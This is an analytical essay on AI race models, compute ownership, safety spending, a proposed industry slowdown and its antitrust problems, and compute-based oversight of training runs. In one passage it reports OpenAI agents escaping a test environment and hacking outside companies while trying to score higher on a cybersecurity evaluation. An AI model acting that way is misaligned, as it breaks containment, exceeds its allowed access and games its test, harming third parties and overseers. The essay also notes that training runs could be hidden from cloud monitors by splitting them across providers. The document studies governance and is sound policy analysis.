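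Favoring the more careful developer doesn't reliably help either. Suppose two developers are identical except that one correctly believes safety takes a lot of compute (A = 10), while the other underestimates how much it takes. If the second developer is very overconfident, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, it is safer to give the careful developer cheap compute. If the second is only slightly overconfident, it can be safer to subsidize the overconfident developer instead. When the careful developer is subsidized, it pulls ahead, its rival moves compute from safety to performance to keep up, and the careful developer can't make up for the lost safety. Subsidizing the overconfident developer reduces the pressure on it to cut safety, and the careful developer gives up less safety to catch up than its rival would.

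Google and Amazon have supplied Anthropic with money and chips. In this model, that support would clearly reduce AI risk only if Anthropic were much more careful than its competitors or got so much compute that they gave up. However, the model assumes that developers care about safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize and suffer further losses. A developer that valued safety for its own sake would behave differently.

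### Counting the racers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

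When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hit them whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda put it in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026). Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. It also raises risk when the number of firms is above the threshold, but below it, extra resources can make firms safer because they have enough to work on safety as well as speed.

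The best theoretical case for concentrated compute is when a few developers each have plenty of it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accordingly suggest that consolidation can help in some circumstances.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead lets every lab keep its own compute as others join. Each lab decides how much of it to put into making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all the labs stand to gain, but a lab that speeds up considers only its own share of that loss. It also knows that arriving first improves its odds of winning the market. An extra month of delay is worth it to a lab only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

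N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, and r is how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. The contest term κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a lab would need a reduction of 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, to accept a one-month delay. A single decision-maker running all the labs would need a reduction of only 0.25%.

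| Racing labs | Reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The dangerous period runs from the time AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted κ so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The direction of the result, that risk rises with more labs, is more informative. It also holds if each new lab adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total. In that case, labs may slow down as others join,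 but the overall risk still rises from one lab to five in the cases Gan calculated.

In Gan's model, the race also depends on how long a lead lasts. At the original value of κ, which sets how decisive a head start is, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With κ halved, three labs would put 8% of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. With κ doubled, they would put in as much as they could and the chance would be 81%. Quick copying by followers therefore slows the race, because it makes arriving first less of an advantage. A compute advantage that nobody can copy speeds up the race until somebody has won that advantage, and then gives the winner time to be careful.

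### What a lead is worth in practice

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities move ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions catch up. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is great enough, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. The follower never pauses. A leader can therefore use its lead to wait, but not for long if the follower is fast.

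In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people's position in a race affects their choices by having 338 participants play a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps for a higher payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback that would affect only the player who made them. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

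Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did the players' attitudes to risk. In an exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was imitation, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates imply that being ahead slightly increased the chance of doing it again. So a lead may help careful players stay careful, but may not make careless players more careful. This is weak evidence about companies, and the setbacks in the game were private, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

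No big compute owner has the kind of lead that makes the leader safe in these models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were about level in compute at the end of 2025, and even a twofold lead is worth only months. A much bigger advantage has also proved hard to turn into better models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China, but that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It uses this to argue that it makes little sense for a country to cut back on safety to get ahead if the lead won't last.

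Concentrated compute ownership also hasn't limited the race to a few developers. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best combination of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months. In the models above, the race depends on the number of developers, so an owner that rents out chips affects it mainly by deciding whom to supply.

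If the chip shortage got bad enough that owners kept their compute for themselves, the race could shrink to Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. In Gan's model, that wouldn't reduce the danger, because five labs race as hard as four and harder than three. Consolidation reduces it only when three or fewer labs remain.

### A leader without rivals

A single dominant owner would avoid most of this competitive pressure. In Armstrong's model, a leader takes every precaution if its lead exceeds its enmity toward rivals, but only because it would lose everything in a disaster and gain nothing by finishing early. A real company, however, would lose far less than the rest of the world.

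A developer with no serious competitors could still misjudge how well its safety work prevents disaster. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to A, the productivity of its safety work. If the developer wants a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and believes A is 100 when it is 10, it will spend enough to get odds of 99 to 1 by its own estimate. The true odds will be 9.9 to 1, which is about a 9% chance of disaster. Removing competitive pressure doesn't correct that mistake. Rivals with different methods might expose it by publishing conflicting test results or hiring away worried staff, and customers could leave. When one company owns the compute, fewer people outside it have the compute to check its work.

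In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra see dangers in both competition and concentration. Competition in late 2024 left the leading labs reportedly charging barely enough to cover their running costs, and it had pushed Meta to give its Llama models away. This helped users and researchers, but Korinek and Vipra warn that openly releasing highly capable models may eventually be unsafe. They also worry that if a company built AGI, its control over the technology could bring an "unprecedented accumulation of power" in politics as well as the economy. They therefore think that measures against concentration could protect society from that power and customers from high prices.

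*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that regulation could help prevent systemic risks from concentration. If most of the economy relied on one model, for example, one flaw could cause failures everywhere at once.

The race models don't include concentration of power as a harm. They treat the outcome as good if the winner's AI works as intended, though Armstrong's enmity term partly captures how much the losers mind. The case for a single secure leader based on these models is therefore weaker for anyone who thinks a company with sole control of AGI would itself be a disaster.

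### The race to the top

In most of these models, safety only puts a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's founders have used the idea of a race to the top to justify developing frontier models. On this view, a safety-focused company has to be at the frontier because it can't study the most dangerous systems or influence industry practice if it is behind.

Each new lab also adds another racer, so its influence has to reduce the danger enough to make up for that. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, which means the cumulative hazard rises from about 0.76 to 1.39. To offset that increase, the third lab's influence would have to cut the hazard from all three labs by roughly 45%. A fifth lab would have much less to make up for, because four labs already race as fast as they can in the model's main version. Entry is therefore easier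 to defend when the race is already crowded, or when someone else would have taken the new lab's place anyway.

An entrant can also influence its rivals by holding back. In Gan's model, a little restraint leads rivals to slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise, they speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times a lab's worth without it, and with five, more than fifteen times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Whether a few large owners could agree to slow down together is a separate question.

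### When customers pay for care

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies when business customers reward careful developers. In its setup, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can then add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents hurt the businesses through fines or damaged reputations, and more training data makes accidents rarer.

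A business with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move. As a result, the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, the return on safety for a single business exceeds the return for the industry by a factor of

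(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of businesses and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. For three businesses with γ = 0.8, the factor is 2.3. If accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each business would buy about 1.5 times as much of it as the industry would choose collectively. With five businesses, the factor is 3.7, but competition leaves each of them with so much less profit that each buys less safety data than it would with two competitors.

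The model provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety training helps every business that uses the model, but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit and never gets all of it. It may invest too little, even when the businesses would collectively pay for more. A company that uses its own model in its own products, as Google does with Gemini in Search, wouldn't have to bargain over the benefit to those products. This is a point in favor of integration, though Tsoy doesn't model this case.

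The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also includes only one model provider, so it can't show what happens when several frontier developers compete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between kinds of risk. It expects fierce competition to lead to considerable safety investment against many kinds of accidents, but argues that frontier developers neglect research on catastrophic risks. It cites a growing number of reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

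Customers can reward only the safety they can observe. A travel agency notices when its chatbot makes things up and can switch to another model. But it can't tell which developer is less likely to lose control of a future system, and a loss of control would affect it whichever developer it had chosen.

### What rivals have copied

The strongest evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what protections they will add if they find them. Anthropic published the first major one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order fits a race to the top, but governments were also pushing for frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to publish them at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, so some might have done so without Anthropic's example.

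The copies may also have made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found little evidence of how well these work in the long term. It also warned that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first.

Some frameworks allow for this. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it can relax its own requirements after announcing the change. A clause like that lets one careless developer weaken another's precautions, much as players in the experiment became less careful after their opponents did. It is also realistic, since a promise the company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much.

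### Safety's share of the compute

A developer can publish a safety framework without giving up much, but giving chips to safety researchers slows its other work or reduces its revenue. The share of compute that goes to safety should therefore be a better measure of its priorities. No leading developer regularly publishes that figure. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes 5% for safety, 50% for capability research and 45% for customers. One frontier lab's accounts show that at least 73% of its 2026 compute spending went to something other than paying customers, but not how much of that went to safety. Safety and capability research also overlap, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

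The best-known commitment is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. Because that amount was fixed, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's growing compute even if OpenAI had kept its promise. If OpenAI had permanently set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips while its fleet quadrupled every year, those chips would have made up 5% of the fleet after one year and just over 1% after two.

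OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. This is the clearest public case of a safety team losing out on compute, but it is one team's account and doesn't show whether competition or an internal disagreement caused the shortage.

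Putting a larger share of compute into safety would help less than it seems to if the race continued. In a paper on racing labs, Gan calculates what happens if every lab must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%. The extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, a smaller drop than if the labs had kept to their old pace.

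The source of the extra compute also matters. Taking it from capability research delays a lab's new models, and a rival may overtake it, while taking it from customers keeps new models on schedule but makes service slower or scarcer. In Gan's paper on allocation, a lab that takes compute from customers, mostly early in the dangerous period, can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

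Companies that own their compute can move chips to safety research more easily than companies that rent it. Google could take chips from advertising or its cloud business without slowing down Gemini or turning away its users. Anthropic would have to take them from its other research or from the customers whose payments cover its leases. Google has not said whether it has ever done this.

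## Can a few compute owners agree to slow down together?

In Gan's race model, labs that decide separately are much less willing to accept a delay than a single decision-maker running all of them would be. If the labs agreed on a common pace and trusted each other to keep to it, they could act more like that single decision-maker without merging.

### Why a small group should find it easier

Economists who study cartels have a simple test for whether an agreement will hold. Suppose n equal companies share a profit, and each takes 1/n of it in every period. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, then the agreement collapses and it earns nothing. If next period's profit is worth δ times as much as this period's, keeping the agreement beats cheating when

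δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two companies need a δ of at least 0.5, and five need 0.8.

A period here is the time it takes the other labs to notice that one is cheating. Suppose every lab thinks there is a 40% chance each year that someone wins the race permanently, making the agreement worthless.

| Time to notice cheating | δ | Most companies that can hold to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.60 | 2 |
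| Six months | 0.77 | 4 |
| Three months | 0.88 | 8 |

The 40% is invented, but the test suggests that quick detection can help an agreement as much as a small membership does.

Rivals would probably notice if a compute owner broke a promise not to build large data centers, because these need hundreds of megawatts and take time to build, and Epoch AI already lists the biggest ones. A promise about how the chips are used is harder to check, because a data center uses a lot of power whether it is training a model or answering customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes, as a first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

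The main compute owners and the leading developers overlap only partly, though. An agreement about the pace of AI development would have to include renters such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and they would lose more from a delay than the owners would.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would cost

Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion for compute in the year to September 2027. At that rate, it would owe $11.5 billion for compute during a 60-day wait and $17.2 billion during a 90-day wait.

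Most of that would still pay for something useful, since Anthropic could keep serving customers. The table assumes that half the compute goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, and that all of this research compute sits idle during the wait. This is close to a worst case, because researchers could carry on with older models. The same chips cost the owner in the table 30% less than the rental price, because it doesn't pay a supplier's margin.

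| | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Renter, research chips stand idle | $5.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Renter, half the idle chips do equally valuable work | $2.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Owner, rents out half the idle chips at the full price | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Owner, rents out half after prices fall 30% | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

If a chip owner and a renter each find other work for half of the chips idled by a slowdown, the owner comes out ahead only because it doesn't pay a supplier's margin. The owner's larger advantage is that it has more uses for idle chips, such as advertising or a cloud business. But Anthropic's customers want more compute than it has, so a renter might do nearly as well in a shortage. Anthropic couldn't save money by canceling its rental of SpaceX's chips, though, because the 90-day notice period is as long as the slowdown.

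The last row is more realistic if everybody waits together. The five leading developers used roughly 40% to 50% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that was for research, a joint wait would put a fifth to a quarter of the world's compute on the market at once. Prices would probably fall, and the owner would lose part of its advantage. Throughout the wait, Anthropic would still pay rent to Google, another party to the agreement, under their contract.

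If the wait also delayed the new model's release, the developer would lose sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day and growing by 47% a quarter. If revenue stayed flat during the wait, Anthropic would give up about $1.5 billion over 60 days and $3.6 billion over 90. It would lose more if customers moved to a competitor that hadn't waited.

Anthropic has enough cash and credit to afford any of these sums. A longer slowdown would be harder. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, but developers signed their leases expecting fast revenue growth. Tech Times argues that the long leases and debt behind each new data center make collective restraint harder, because a slowdown could disrupt repayments and chip orders as well as research. The financing platform behind Anthropic's $35 billion chip deal is meant to support more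 than 20 gigawatts of projects by 2028.

### From an open letter to a lawsuit

The 2026 calls for a slowdown followed a security failure at OpenAI. On July 21, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

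A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but didn't call for a slowdown yet. Senior executives signed too (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Willison (2026) later put the number of signatures at 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that companies and governments had to lay the groundwork early or they would be unable to coordinate when they needed to.

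Amodei went further on September 12, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were the July breach and evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. He said some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call.

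Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, seeking an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

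The Trump administration was unsympathetic to the request for an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the companies as wanting a broad exemption, although Amodei had written of a narrow one. Earlier in the year, senators had sought to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one when the users sued.

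On September 29 the White House offered a substitute, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

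Anthropic then decided to slow down alone, though Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that it wouldn't. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't seem to see the delay as a serious loss.

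### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, including those in which competitors fix prices or limit output, because customers then pay more for less. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to improve products more slowly could be treated either way, because it limits how good a chatbot service gets but not how much of it anyone sells.

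Safety isn't an easy defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defense that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and settled when they agreed to stop. A lab that wants time for safety work is more sympathetic than carmakers delaying a protective technology, but a case against labs could rest on a similar legal theory.

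The law punishes companies for agreeing to slow down, but Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own, and OpenAI can independently decide to do the same. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The subscribers' case therefore depends on whether the September statements amounted to an agreement or only to several companies supporting the same policy. Lehane's confirmation of joint work probably helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace.

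Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 it said it didn't intend to challenge a plan by drug companies to share information about factories for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the chatbot users' lawsuit. Congress could prevent such suits with a statutory exemption that removes the liability itself. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense when they act under a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

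Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined these conflicts, mainly under European law, in a 2021 article on competition law and cooperative AI development. The proposals they reviewed included OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. They found that some forms of cooperation could raise competition concerns, and suggested designing cooperation to reduce them. Sharing safety research or allowing outside inspection is much easier to defend than agreeing who will build what and when, and a joint slowdown is closer to such an agreement. Europe has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants, and the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

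In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts were the Chamber's own contributors, so their views may not represent the profession.

Compute owners have the most direct control over the pace of AI development, but they would face more legal risk than developers if they agreed to slow down together. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to rent out fewer chips so that everyone trained more slowly, they would be limiting output in the ordinary sense, and every cloud customer would pay more. Developers could agree on a rule about when a new model may do AI research without agreeing on chips or prices.

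### Would a pact protect the incumbents?

Ferguson objects that the companies want both permission to coordinate and barriers to entry that shield them from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Leaders that stop racing could spend less on research and keep their customers. Safety rules can also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

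A wait that applied only to the leaders could shrink their lead instead of protecting it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a 90-day wait could cut that lead to about one month if the followers kept their pace. The followers might slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' models, but the leaders would still lose time and pay for compute while they waited.

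The danger to competition depends on what else the pact allows or requires. An exemption that covered only the timing of AI-led research at the frontier, with outside evaluators reporting publicly, would leave newcomers free to catch up. Ferguson's suspicion would be justified if the same companies could also discuss prices, customers or chip supply, or if every newcomer had to meet costly rules that the leaders had helped write.

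## Do regulators gain or lose leverage when few companies own the compute?

If a law required every developer to slow down, developers wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to do so. But a government can enforce such a law only if it can find and stop large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for doing this through compute.

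Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of AI chips. Chips are detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power. They cite an estimate of only about 140 data centers of roughly 100 megawatts or more in 2023. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can deny others the use of it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are quantifiable, because a regulator can count them and look up their speed. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

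Concentrated ownership of data centers seems to add to regulators' leverage. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator that could inspect those companies could cover most of it. Chip makers control how much compute will exist next year, but only the owner of a data center can stop a training run already under way.

Sastry and colleagues caution that small specialized models can be dangerous without much compute, that better algorithms weaken any control based on chips, and that a government controlling compute could abuse that power.

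### The cloud company as a checkpoint

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out compute take on a role similar to that of banks, which check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments to the government. These companies would protect the models on their machines from theft, keep records of how much compute each customer uses, verify what developers tell regulators, and cut off customers that break the rules.

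Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. The cloud company checks who the customer is and who owns it. It then estimates the size of the run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and a typical utilization rate, using billing data or reasonable assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that the run needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That looks high, since 38,000 would be enough given an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Either way, very few customers rent that many chips, so the cloud company can ignore the other customers.

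The cloud company also has to work out whether the customer is training a model or doing something else, such as serving a chatbot. Training keeps the chips steadily busy and sends heavy traffic between them but little to the internet, while a chatbot constantly exchanges data with its users. In one set of experiments, software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may still be too high. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 largest jobs were frontier training runs, and the software got 5% of each kind wrong, it would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. The provider would have to follow up with the customers before reporting anyone.

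A developer could hide a training run by splitting it between several providers. Providers can partly counter this by monitoring how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Without the customer's code and data, they can't see which data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that security features built into chips will eventually let developers prove such things without revealing anything else.

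### Which of these duties are law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, and to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models that large. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require cloud companies to run "Customer Identification Programs", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of that March, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

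California's bill SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large clusters to identify customers who might train a powerful model and to keep the ability to shut those customers down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The nearest thing to a checkpoint in force today is an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS (2026) closed most of that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19.

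The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. That many would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Networked data centers that work as one count together, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

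An operator has to know whether a big customer is Chinese, but federal law appears not to require it to ask whether an American customer is training a dangerous model.

### What integration takes away

When a company trains a model on its own chips instead of renting them from another company, no other company knows about the training run.

| Step | Developer rents from another company | Developer uses its own data center |
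|---|---|---|
| Getting the chips | Signs a contract that gives its name, the number of chips and the dates | Managers reassign chips between divisions |
| Running the job | The supplier meters chip-hours, power and network traffic | The same meters exist, but only the developer reads them |
| Reporting a large run | The regulator can compare two sets of records | One company writes both the record and the report |
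| Refusing a risky project | The supplier can decline the sale or end the contract | Nobody outside the company can refuse |
| Stopping a violation | The regulator can order the supplier to cut off the developer | The regulator has to order the developer to stop itself |

Heim and colleagues say rules should cover a company's internal use of compute as well as its customers' use. They say companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the compute supplier and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

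Part-ownership weakens the check too. If Amazon reported Anthropic for a violation, it could lose cloud revenue and reduce the value of its own shares. A supplier with no stake in its customer has less to lose, but it still wants to be paid. Suppliers also rarely judge whether a customer's AI is safe. One exception is Elon Musk's claimed right to take SpaceX's chips back from Anthropic.

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a forum post, argues that AI would be easiest to slow down if a single company controlled each stage of production but no company controlled more than one. Developers would then have no rivals to race, and any alarmed supplier could hold up everyone else. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of refusing to support a dangerous project, the chance that at least one refused would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the three merged, it would be 30%.

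Their independence is doubtful, since all three would make money from the project and might hear the same reassurances. A monopolist could also refuse to supply for commercial reasons and call it caution. But the double markup from the chatbot example supports the post's argument. Two separate monopolists sell half as much as one integrated company would, which is bad for customers but helps someone trying to slow AI down.

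Even Google depends on outside chip suppliers, so a government could restrict its future supply, though not quickly enough to stop a training run on chips the company already has. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, which would at least let regulators see how many an integrated company holds.

*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre 2024) suggests that integration could hide key inputs from regulators but might also help companies meet strict privacy and cybersecurity standards. A company that runs its own data centers doesn't have to rely on another company's physical security or share model files with a supplier. When a developer rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX at once, each provider sees only part of the developer's activity. Inspectors allowed inside an integrated company could see everything in one place, so integration reduces regulators' leverage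 more when they have to rely on another company's records than when they can inspect directly.

### Companies that governments depend on

A few large owners are easier to watch than hundreds of small ones, but they are also harder to punish. In December 2022, the Pentagon divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five hyperscalers. Suspending one of them from running data centers could disrupt the work of the government itself, hospitals and banks. An order to stop a single training run would do much less damage, so it is a more believable threat.

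Hyperscalers can also use their investments to bargain, because governments compete for data centers. Heim and colleagues worry that developers would move to countries with weaker rules, so they consider international coordination essential. Regulators also need technical knowledge that the companies they regulate mostly hold.

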